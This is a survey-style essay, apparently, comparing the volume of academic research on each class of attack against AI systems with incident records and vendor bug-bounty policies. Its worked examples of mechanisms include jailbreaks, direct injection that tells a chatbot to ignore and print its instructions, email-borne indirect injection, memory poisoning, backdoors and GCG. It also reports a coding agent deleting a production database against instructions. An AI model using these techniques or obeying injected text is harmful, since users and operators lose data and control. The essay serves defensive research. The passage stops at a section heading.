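# What the distribution of academic attack research reveals about blind spots in AI security

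## Kinds of attack on AI systems and how they are studied and recorded

AI security is the study of how people attack AI systems and how to protect those systems. Its core is adversarial machine learning, which deals with attacks that exploit how a model learns from data, rather than ordinary break-ins on the computers that run it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that more than 11,000 works in the field appeared on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

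Those papers concentrate on some attack classes (groups of attacks that work by the same mechanism) and barely cover others. A class with few papers may be a blind spot, meaning a threat that gets less research than its likely harm and tractability warrant, or researchers may be sensibly spending their time elsewhere. To tell which, one must compare the papers with records of what goes wrong, but the two use different terms and describe different things.

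Misuse of AI is mostly a separate subject from attacks on it. A fraudster who clones a voice with a working speech generator has misused the generator but has not attacked it. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on AI from misuse of AI that functions properly.

### Attacks on models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The classic method is to solve an optimisation problem: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t, where x is the original input, δ is the change to it, f is the model and t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, approximates how noticeable it is.

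Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam emails with words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails began to block legitimate messages too. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. In the first published version, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then behaved normally except on images with the patch, which it gave the attacker's label.

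Model extraction and membership inference attacks obtain information from a model. In model extraction, a customer of a paid prediction service sends it many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals something about that person's finances. One of the simplest methods works because models make smaller errors on data they trained on. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training records.

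Language models can be attacked with text. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an attacker might write a forbidden question in Morse code, which the model can read but its safety training may not have covered. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a shopper who tells a store's chatbot to ignore its instructions and print them out. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email with a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both kinds of injection work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

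Researchers use the names of attacks loosely. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" often refer to the same attack, with "jailbreak" describing the result and "prompt injection" the mechanism. This overlap is a minor nuisance for readers but a bigger problem for anyone counting papers on each kind of attack.

### Attacks on agents

An AI agent is a language model that plans, keeps state and acts through tools over several steps. It might read a mailbox, look up a price and place an order. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still in its early stages. That December, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, released a list of the top ten risks for agents. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it (OWASP, 2025).

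Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory or document collection, where it takes effect when the agent later recalls it. For example, a purchasing agent might read a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, save a note of the change, and pay the wrong people a month later. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes poisoned memory triggering hidden behaviour across sessions and agents.

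Malicious tools and skills are add-ons that do something besides their advertised job, such as a spreadsheet plug-in that also steals passwords. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a task. OWASP classifies these as supply-chain vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes that category as covering compromised prompts and agents as well as tools.

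In an attack between agents, the attacker uses one agent to reach the next. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email worm that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Other assistants may then read those emails. Insecure communication between agents has its own entry in the OWASP list, as reproduced by Giskard (2025), a company that writes on AI security.

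Manipulation of goals and plans changes what the agent is trying to do. An attacker might use a week of harmless-looking support tickets to make a refund agent prioritize speed over proof of purchase, until it pays unchecked claims. Long-horizon manipulation is this kind of steering through many steps or sessions, each of which may look harmless alone. The Crescendo attack, a forerunner aimed at chatbots, jailbreaks a model through a series of seemingly benign prompts.

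These classes overlap in practice. An attacker can use a hostile web page (indirect prompt injection) to plant a false note in an agent's memory (memory poisoning) that later changes the agent's plan. Whoever records the case has to choose a label.

### How researchers build and judge an attack paper

An attack paper starts from a threat model, which states the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge, access and resources. In the road sign example, the attacker wants a car to misread the sign, can reach the sign but not the car's training data, and has only a few stickers. The attack method depends most on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. White-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers use them mainly to test a system against the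 worst case.

Classes of attack also differ in the access they require. Membership inference may need only queries, while indirect prompt injection needs control of a page or document that the model will read. A backdoor usually needs some control over both the training data and the later input, which is more access than most attackers have. Researchers tend to report an attacker's effort as a number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

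The rest of the paper presents a method and tests it on chosen models and data, usually against earlier attacks and some defences. The main figure reported is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Studies define that goal differently. Some jailbreak methods search for prompts that make a reply begin with "Sure", which suggests compliance without proving that anything harmful follows. AgentDojo, a test suite for agents with 629 security cases, checks what the agent changed in the simulated environment. Success rates on these two measures cannot be compared. Vassilev and colleagues found results "routinely incomparable" even among papers on defences against adversarial examples and poisoning, because the papers do not share assumptions and methods.

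Reviewers for academic conferences then decide what to publish. The four main security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a smaller conference, IEEE SaTML, serves people who work in both fields. Security venues also publish systematisation of knowledge (SoK) papers, which organise existing research in an area and give a rough view of where effort has gone. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, from SaTML 2025, cites 43 attack papers and 8 defence papers, according to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026).

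### Vulnerabilities, demonstrations, attempts and harm

An incident is a publicly recorded event involving an AI system. Catalogues differ on whether an event must have caused harm to count, so totals often mix different things.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack could use. Companies disagree on what qualifies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed AI vendors' disclosure policies and found that jailbreaks and hallucinations were the problems that vendors most often ruled out of scope.

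A demonstration shows that an attack works, often on a live product, but has no known victim. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The paper reporting the attack had "real-world exploit" in its title, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, classes it as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

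An attempted attack is one made by a real attacker, whether or not it succeeds. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to claim pandemic unemployment benefits by fooling its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

Realised harm means that a real party suffered a real consequence. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing wigs got fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A no-adversary failure is harm, or a near miss, that no attacker triggered. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database after repeated instructions to change nothing.

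The share of events in the registry that involve realised harm depends mostly on how many research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed flaws the curators collected. Only 5 of the 285 records in those two categories involve realised harm, compared with 179 of the other 202, which cover attacks in the wild and failures with no adversary. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the overall share as a failure rate, since nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble.

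### Comparing papers with incidents

An attack class's relative attention is the ratio r/h, where r is its share of papers and h is its share of recorded incidents. A ratio above 1 means the class makes up a larger share of the literature than of the incident record, and a ratio below 1 means it makes up a smaller share. The numbers in this table are invented, for 1,000 papers and 200 incidents.

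| Attack class (invented figures) | Papers | r | Incidents | h | r/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 400 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 100 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Memory poisoning | 20 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| All other classes | 480 | 0.48 | 148 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

It could be wrong to conclude from the table that research effort should move from adversarial examples to indirect prompt injection, or that memory poisoning should be left alone because it already gets twice its share.

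Memory poisoning can go unnoticed because poisoned memory acts long after the attacker has left, so victims may blame the damage on an ordinary error. If 20 such incidents took place and only 2 were recorded, while every other class had a complete record, the true h would be 20/218, about 0.09, and r/h would fall from 2 to 0.22. The class that seemed to get twice its share of attention would actually get less than a quarter of it. In general, if d is the fraction of a class's incidents that are recorded and D is the fraction for all incidents together, the measured ratio equals the true one multiplied by D/d, so stealthier attacks look better studied. Small counts also make the ratio unreliable. A third recorded incident would cut the measured ratio for memory poisoning from 2 to about 1.3, and with no recorded incidents the ratio is undefined.

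Something like this may have happened with prompt injection. In August 2026 OWASP published a new ranking of risks in applications built on language models, for which it says it tested expert opinion against thousands of incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, the project pooled 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first. Raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if practitioners overrated the threat. The pool also combines software flaws with harms to people.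 If OWASP is right, research that helps defenders can make a class of attack look over-studied, because it lowers h and so raises r/h.

Mismatched categories cause a different error. Piao and colleagues sorted conference papers by type of technical attack, using a scheme they built from academic surveys, but sorted incidents by a general taxonomy of AI risks. They found that academics worked on technical flaws while most public incidents concerned content safety. Some of that gap is real, and some may come from using two classification schemes. Such schemes rarely match, partly because, as Kato and colleagues point out, existing taxonomies of attacks do not describe the harm each attack causes in the world, whereas news reports and incident entries usually do. In the invented table, suppose a cataloguer files 30 of the 40 indirect prompt injections under "data leak". Their h drops to 0.05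 and r/h rises from 0.5 to 2, even though the incidents are the same. Counting failures that involve no adversary among the incidents distorts the comparison less, because it shrinks h for every attack class by the same factor. The ratios all rise, but their order stays the same.

The ratio does not account for severity. If each of the 10 adversarial-example incidents cost $1 million and each of the other 190 cost $10,000, adversarial examples would account for 84% of the losses, and their ratio would be about 0.5 by cost instead of 8 by count. Real catalogues seldom allow this correction. Kumar and colleagues left financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources reported it, and they counted each campaign as one record regardless of how many victims it had.

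So r/h is mainly useful for finding classes that deserve a closer look, since a low value has to be explained before it can be called neglect.

### Why a literature may be thin

There are four usual explanations for a little-studied class, and they call for different responses.

A kind of attack may have few papers because it is unimportant. Some attacks require access that few attackers have. Kiribuchi and colleagues list access to physical memory among the requirements for Rowhammer attacks, which corrupt a model by flipping bits in the memory that holds it. If few attackers can get that access, and those who can have easier ways to do damage, a handful of papers is enough.

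An attack class may have few papers because it is new. For example, nobody could study the poisoning of agents' long-term memory before agents had such memory. A new class should have a small but fast-growing literature, and the gap in research will close with time. It becomes a blind spot only if deployment and harm keep growing faster than the research.

Some kinds of attack may receive little research because they are hard to study. A jailbreak experiment needs a model and a list of prompts, while an experiment on long-horizon manipulation needs an agent that keeps state, a believable environment, and a way to judge a whole course of action when no single step is wrong. Whether the lack of research is a blind spot depends on why the attack is hard to study. If researchers lack a test environment that a funded team could build in a year, the neglect is real and fixable. If nobody can observe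 the outcome with reasonable effort and funding, the difficulty may justify the lack of research even where the harm is serious.

Researchers may also have overlooked the attack, so that few study it even though it is harmful and the experiments are feasible. This is the clearest kind of blind spot but the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence against the other three explanations. Publication dates help show whether a class is new, and the resources used in existing experiments help show whether it is hard to study. Importance is harder to judge, since an overlooked attack may be missing from both the incident record and the literature because nobody was looking for it.

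## Which attacks published papers study, compared with reported incidents

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to compare attack papers with real attacks. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, so they could describe systems that academics rarely see from the inside.

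The gradient in the title is the calculation behind most well-known adversarial examples. It shows how a model's output would shift with each small change to the input, so an attacker can pick the most damaging changes. The title came out of a research seminar in July 2022, where attendees from industry kept saying "Real attackers guess", as Apruzzese and colleagues recalled in slides for a later talk.

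### Spam, phishing and malware detectors

In papers on evading spam filters, the defence is usually a single classifier that reads a post and blocks or allows it, and the attacker can see the result and try again. Facebook's defence had four layers. It looked for bots and scripts, then checked whether the account or access token was legitimate, then looked for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting very fast. It examined the content last, using deep-learning models of the kind that papers attack. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts to probe the content model will probably trip the bot detector first. A blocked spammer also cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may bring a ban one day and a CAPTCHA the next. This description comes from Facebook itself and gives no figures for how much spam gets past each layer, but it shows that the usual experiment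 leaves out much of the defence.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in use. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that relies heavily on news reports and held more than 1,600 of them at the time. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. They then asked a security company whether such attacks had ever been used against its phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that checks whether a web page is imitating a known brand. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might conceivably be adversarial examples.

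The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Phishers had restyled the company name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the logo out on 13. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar ones for decades against software that reads text in images. The paper concludes that gradients were unlikely to be involved but acknowledges that it cannot prove this, because a change based on an educated guess can look like one calculated with gradients.

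Their sample was also limited to pages that left the detector unsure, so analysts would not have seen an adversarial example good enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

Their third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, so the organisers ranked them by number of queries, the usual measure in attack papers. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982. Ranking by time would have given a different order. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, finished on day 42, the last day, after watching the leader board and switching to a method that needed fewer queries. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack and may have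 spent little human effort on it. Calendar days overstate the winners' work, since they spent some of the time waiting, but an attack that uses few queries may still need two experts and several weeks.

In a 2020 malware competition, the winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got past every detector, including that one, by embedding each malicious program inside another program file.

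All of these cases concern evasion, where a criminal wants a detector to miss something. They are good evidence that attackers who face detectors start with simple methods, but they provide no evidence about whether anyone poisons training data or steals models.

### What 88 conference papers assumed

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the proceedings of the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 131 looked relevant. They excluded 43, including all work on federated learning (training one model across many devices without pooling their data), and kept 88. Two authors independently answered twelve questions about each paper, then met to resolve disagreements.

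About half of the papers (52%) studied evasion, roughly 20% each studied poisoning and membership inference, and about 10% studied model stealing. By 2021 evasion's share was falling and poisoning's was rising. One suggested explanation is that researchers were responding to a 2020 survey in which companies named poisoning as their main worry. If so, researchers do respond to practitioners' concerns, at least when those concerns are published. Nearly three quarters of the papers were mainly about attacks rather than defences.

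About 63% of the papers used image data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where machine learning systems encounter criminal activity every day. The share using images fell from more than 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021, when attacks on speech recognition became popular. The choice of model changed less. Across the three years, 78 of the 88 papers considered only neural networks, although companies also use simpler models such as decision trees, some of which have no gradient to compute.

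Of the 88 papers, 57% measured some kind of cost, 27% did not mention cost, and the rest mentioned it without measuring it. Attack papers mostly counted queries, and defence papers mostly measured how much a defence reduced performance. Only three papers gave a cost in money, for expenses such as projectors and paid queries. None counted human labour, which the phishing competition suggests may be the largest expense.

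Attacker knowledge was much harder to count. Where a paper considered several attackers, Apruzzese and colleagues recorded only the weakest, reasoning that weak attackers are closer to real ones. A paper that tested both a white-box and a black-box attack was therefore counted as black-box. They also did not total the results, because no two papers described quite the same situation. We therefore can't tell from their survey how often researchers assume an attacker with full knowledge, though they observed that most defence papers assume one by default.

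Papers use the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box inconsistently, so counting papers by label groups together attackers with different knowledge and access. One paper's white-box attacker knew the training data, while another's did not, and a third paper called that second attacker grey-box. One sentence described a black-box attacker as having "no access to the target model" but being able to send it queries.

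The blind spots identified in the survey are mostly in how experiments were designed. About 80% of the papers attacked a model alone, without the filters and preprocessing that surround it in a product. Only about 20% tested anything deployed in the real world, and none of those tests involved a system like Facebook's, whose decisions outsiders can barely observe. According to the survey, each paper was sound on its own, and the gaps appear only across all 88. Even a heavily studied attack class can have these gaps. Evasion had more papers than any other class, yet a bank that wanted to know how a fraudster would evade its systems would have found little guidance.

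### Papers, incidents and company policies from 2020 to 2024

The fullest direct comparison of papers with incidents is by Piao and colleagues. It also covers the flaws that AI companies ask outsiders to report.

The papers they studied come from a GitHub list of AI security work at the same four conferences, for 2020 to 2024. They give the size of this collection as 359 in one place and 260 in another. An appendix explains that they screened 359 papers and kept 260, after dropping those about usability or about using AI to detect attacks and find software bugs. Their incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. They kept the 320 that involved any of the 264 AI vendors in their study, which they found through the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm.

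Model extraction and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) together made up about a quarter of the papers. Adversarial examples, poisoning and extraction together made up more than half. Discrimination and toxic content was the largest group of incidents, at 26%. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 25%, and misinformation made up 15%.

Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation add up to 41%, the figure Piao and colleagues use in their recommendations. Elsewhere they put toxic content and false information at 47%. Those two are only parts of the categories that add up to 41%, so 47% cannot be right if the other numbers are, and 41% is the safer figure.

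The company policies are a rough guide to what defenders think is worth fixing. Of the 264 vendors, 96 had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how those 48 treated some of the problems they named.

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
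| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages cover only the few companies that mentioned each problem, so if one company changed its mind about model extraction, 90% would become 80%. The ten companies that accept prompt injection are 71% of those that mentioned it, but about 4% of all the vendors.

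Google accepts reports of model extraction because models contain valuable intellectual property. It rejects reports of jailbreaks, arguing that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent entirely. OpenAI has argued that such problems do not suit a bounty programme because nobody can fix them directly. Other companies complained that AI flaws were hard to reproduce or had no measurable effect on security. In general, a flaw was most likely to qualify if it broke an ordinary security rule, for example by exposing one customer's data to another.

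Vendors sometimes still want reports of the flaws they exclude. Several take reports of harmful output through a separate channel, and Anthropic extended its bounty programme to flaws in its safeguards. Companies that do pay for AI flaws seldom pay less than they do for ordinary ones. Of 33 programmes that published their rewards, 20 used the same scale for both, 9 paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and 4 paid less.

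Vendors and academics agree on model extraction, which is the subject of a quarter of the papers and nearly always qualifies for a report to vendors. Researchers published the first extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first companies to state that they accepted reports of it. By then the academic vocabulary was well established, and vendors may have taken their lists partly from it, so the agreement may not reflect two independent judgments.

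### Working the ratio for model extraction

Piao and colleagues give a usable share of papers only for extraction and inversion, so this topic is the natural one for testing the ratio r/h. Its share of papers, r, is about 0.25, but its share of incidents, h, has to be inferred. They report that the categories covering model theft and adversarial examples account for less than 10% of incidents. This must refer to the category for security vulnerabilities and attacks, because adding the category for weak or unreliable systems would bring the total to 29%. Extraction is only part of the security category, so h is below 0.10 and r/h is above 2.5.

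How firm is that? The table recalculates the lower limit under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | r | h is below | r/h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| The same papers counted against all 359 screened | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Every privacy incident counted as model inversion | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Model stealing only, at its 2019–2021 share | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

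The second row matters little, because the appendix shows that 260 is the right number. Model inversion is an attack on privacy, and Piao and colleagues filed privacy incidents separately, at 11% of the total. The third row allows for this, but much too generously. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), which analyses 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025, argues that researchers have concentrated on what models memorise from training data while more pressing harms come from other sources, such as data collection, leaks during use and agents. If that is correct, few of the recorded privacy incidents involve inversion.

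The last row is the most instructive. Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked at the same conferences in a partly overlapping period, classed about 10% of papers as model stealing, less than half the share that Piao and colleagues give to extraction and inversion. The difference probably comes more from the categories than from a change in the field. Apruzzese and colleagues put membership inference, another 20% of papers, in its own class and had no separate class for inversion. The quarter of papers that Piao and colleagues count as extraction and inversion includes some work on privacy as well as work on stealing models.

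So the ratio is probably above 1, possibly far above, since all these figures are lower limits. That doesn't show extraction is over-studied, because the record may miss most thefts, as with memory poisoning in the invented example. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fix technical attacks quietly or never detect the attacker. If a model theft is one tenth as likely to enter the database as the average incident, the lower limit of 2.5 falls to 0.25, and we can no longer tell from the data whether extraction gets too much attention or too little.

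### Keeping only the security incidents

The mismatch between technical papers and incidents that mostly concern content comes partly from counting incidents that had no attacker. A fair comparison would include only incidents in which somebody attacked an AI system.

Piao and colleagues do not report how many incidents were security attacks, but their other figures put limits on the number. Security attacks and weak or unreliable systems together account for 29% of incidents. Weak or unreliable systems account for at most 25%, because they are part of the broader group of failures and limitations, which has that share. Security attacks must therefore account for at least about 4%, and the paper's other remark puts them below 10%. That is between about 13 and 31 of the 319 incidents in the breakdown.

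This restriction removes the headline mismatch by definition, because every remaining incident is technical. The narrower question is whether those 13 to 31 incidents involve a similar mix of attacks to the 260 papers. Extraction and inversion would have to account for between three and eight of the incidents to have the same share in both. Nobody has published the actual count. It would be useful despite the small numbers, because if a quarter of recorded attacks were extraction or inversion, the chance of finding none among 13 incidents would be only about 2%.

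The best substitute is Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 search of the same database, which returned 2 and 6 results. This suggests that the kind of attack with the most papers hardly appeared in the record. The evidence is weak, though, because a reporter covering a fooled face scanner is unlikely to write "adversarial machine learning".

The restriction may also remove too much. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot to produce abuse, a cataloguer could reasonably file the result under toxic content or malicious use. Piao and colleagues matched harmful output to toxic or misleading content when they compared company policies with incidents. Some of the 41% may therefore have begun with an attack, but someone would have to reread the reports to find out.

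The sample is also limited to incidents involving the chosen vendors, which include large consumer platforms. OpenAI accounts for about a fifth of all company mentions, and Twitter/X leads the misuse category. Incidents from banks, hospitals or carmakers would probably involve less misinformation and more fraud or equipment failure. The record ends in December 2024, when few companies had given agents much to do, so it cannot show whether research on agents is keeping up with attacks on them.

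### From image classifiers to language models

Since 2022, the literature has shifted away from the classifiers that Apruzzese and colleagues complained about. Even among the conference papers up to 2024, more than 64% were about adversarial attacks or instruction tuning, the category closest to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Conference papers are a small part of the literature. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, groups publications by their citations and wording. Its *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* identifies 84 groups that concern both fields. Among the groups that were both large and fast-growing, the one on the security and safety of language models was growing fastest. The largest was on privacy and security in federated learning, with 5,020 papers in five years. Apruzzese and colleagues left that subject out of their critique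 of the field, which is the best known. ETO's groups mix attacks, defences and applications, so r cannot be calculated from them.

Counts by attack class are scarcer, and some are circular because the search terms determine which classes are counted. Singh and Gupta (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed 410 publications and found that jailbreaks and adversarial prompts were central to the field. But they collected those publications using a short list of search terms that included "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" and omitted poisoning, backdoors and agents. Such a search cannot reveal a neglected class that its terms leave out.

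*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) provides a sounder count. The researchers, who work at Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract every attack named in 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They counted only attacks on a model in use, which excludes poisoning and backdoors. Of the 863 papers that named at least one such attack, 712 (83%) named a jailbreak and 192 (22%) named a prompt injection. Attacks that extract private information appeared in 55, and attacks that slow a service down or run up its costs appeared in 49. A paper could count in several classes.

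The extraction seems reliable, since people who checked 200 of the classifications agreed with 92% of them. The choice of papers is more doubtful. All 932 come from a database run by Promptfoo, which publishes no criteria for inclusion. Iyer and colleagues looked for 26 relevant attack papers from an independent survey and found only 8 in their collection. They argue that any bias would favour popular topics, so neglected ones must be even more neglected than they appear. That follows only if the database favours topics that are popular in the field at large. If its curators were mainly interested in jailbreaks and skipped papers on privacy, privacy would look less studied than it is.

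A paper can also name an attack without studying it. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with older ones, so a well-known attack appears in many papers. The most frequent is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which appears in 376 of the 932 papers under 29 different names. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a model answer a forbidden question when added to the end of it. The field changed its targets, but four years after Apruzzese and colleagues published their critique, the standard point of comparison was still a gradient-based attack, the kind they had doubted anyone used.

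The 83% figure for jailbreaks is therefore an upper limit on the share of these papers that are mainly about them. Jailbreaks still clearly dominate this collection, but only 3 of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks in company policies treated them as a flaw worth reporting. These figures are consistent with vendors being too dismissive, particularly now that a jailbroken model can do more damage than it could in 2023, and also with researchers favoring jailbreaks because they are easy to test.

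Attacks that slow a service down or run up its costs are in the opposite position. They appear in about 6% of the papers, and Piao and colleagues found only two mentions of resource consumption in the policies they examined, one accepting it and one excluding it. Yet the attacks seem to work well. Iyer and colleagues cite one that made a model produce 46 times as much text as normal, and another that made it 100 times slower. None of the six public test suites they examined covers this kind of attack. These attacks meet part of the definition of a blind spot, since few papers study them and the experiments are clearly feasible, but evidence of harm is missing. A company that receives an inflated computing bill has no obvious reason to publicise it.

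The balance is slowly shifting. Iyer and colleagues also sorted 2,521 distinct attacks by the attacker's goal. The share that aimed to get past a model's safety training fell from 92% in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, even though the number of such attacks grew. Over the same period, the share that aimed to hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. Most of that growth probably reflects the spread of agents, because a hijacking attack needs a model that can act. The connection is clearest in indirect prompt injection, where 45 of the 49 varieties they classified aim to make the model do something it should not, and the other 4 aim to disrupt a service.

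## Where research on attacks against AI agents is dense and where it is thin

Apruzzese, Piao and their colleagues counted conference papers, but their counts stop in 2024, too early to include much work on agents. Three reviews from 2026 cover that work. One sorts papers by the part of the agent they concern and how long an attack takes to have an effect. Another sorts attacks by how they work, and the third looks at what researchers have tested in experiments.

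*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers, selected from 1,634 records found by searching four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026. Papers at leading conferences qualified automatically. Preprints from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations. Newer preprints were exempt from this minimum if they addressed a topic with few papers, and 26 of the 116 papers were included under this exemption.

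*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) lists 284 separate attacks drawn from 98 sources, which were selected from 186 candidates published by July 2026. The sources include security advisories and incident reports as well as papers. Two attacks count as separate if they work differently, or if the attacker needs different access or plants the attack in a different place. Trying the same attack on another model or rewording the prompt does not count as a new attack.

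In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) gathered 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and examined the 22 that ran an attack on an agent and released public artefacts, such as code, prompts, data or test scripts. They also examined 11 benchmarks (reusable test suites), ten of which came from the same 22 studies.

The three reviews' samples overlap. All three discuss AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' memories and document collections, and Truong-Le and colleagues cite Chu. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples would be.

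### Prompt injection and tools

Truong-Le and colleagues assigned each attack to one of eight classes according to its decisive mechanism. One source can describe attacks from several classes, so the source counts in this table add up to more than 98.

| Attack class | Sources | Separate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 38 | 57 |
| Attacks on tools and tool connections | 21 | 70 |
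| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 21 | 34 |
| Skills and supply chain | 17 | 51 |
| Backdoors | 14 | 19 |
| Attacks between agents | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks on computer-use and coding agents | 10 | 24 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 4 | 11 |

Prompt injection has the most sources, but tools have the most separate attacks because sources on tools describe more attacks each, an average of 3.3 compared with 1.5 for prompt injection. These counts also depend on how the two classes are defined. Truong-Le and colleagues classify an instruction hidden in a tool's description as a tool attack, but many researchers would call it indirect prompt injection. Under that definition, prompt injection would have an even larger lead in sources.

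At the other end of the table, only four sources cover the manipulation of goals, tasks and plans, the class closest to long-horizon manipulation. The number is low partly because Truong-Le and colleagues used seven groups of search terms, including separate groups for memory poisoning, multi-agent attacks and the supply chain, but none for goals or planning. The supply-chain terms alone produced 50 of the 186 candidates. The broad search, which included "hijack", could still have found papers on goal manipulation, but there were fewer chances to find them.

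A paper on manipulated plans could also have been counted in another class. When an attacker uses a web page to change an agent's plan, the coding rules classify the attack as prompt injection if the agent was simply obeying hostile text. The count of four papers on manipulated plans is therefore probably too low, though the true number would have to be five times as high to match memory poisoning.

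Two coders, working independently, agreed fairly well on how to classify attacks but much less on which attacks to count. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists. Both coders had assigned a class to 159 of the shared attacks, and they chose the same class for 79% of these. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75. A later review of the disagreements produced the final list of 284 attacks. The counts for the smallest classes are the least certain, since a few decisions about what to count could change 11 attacks to 6 or 16.

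Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their numbers describe the literature and don't measure how common or harmful these attacks are. For the ratio r/h, they give r for agents but not h.

### Seven layers and four timescales

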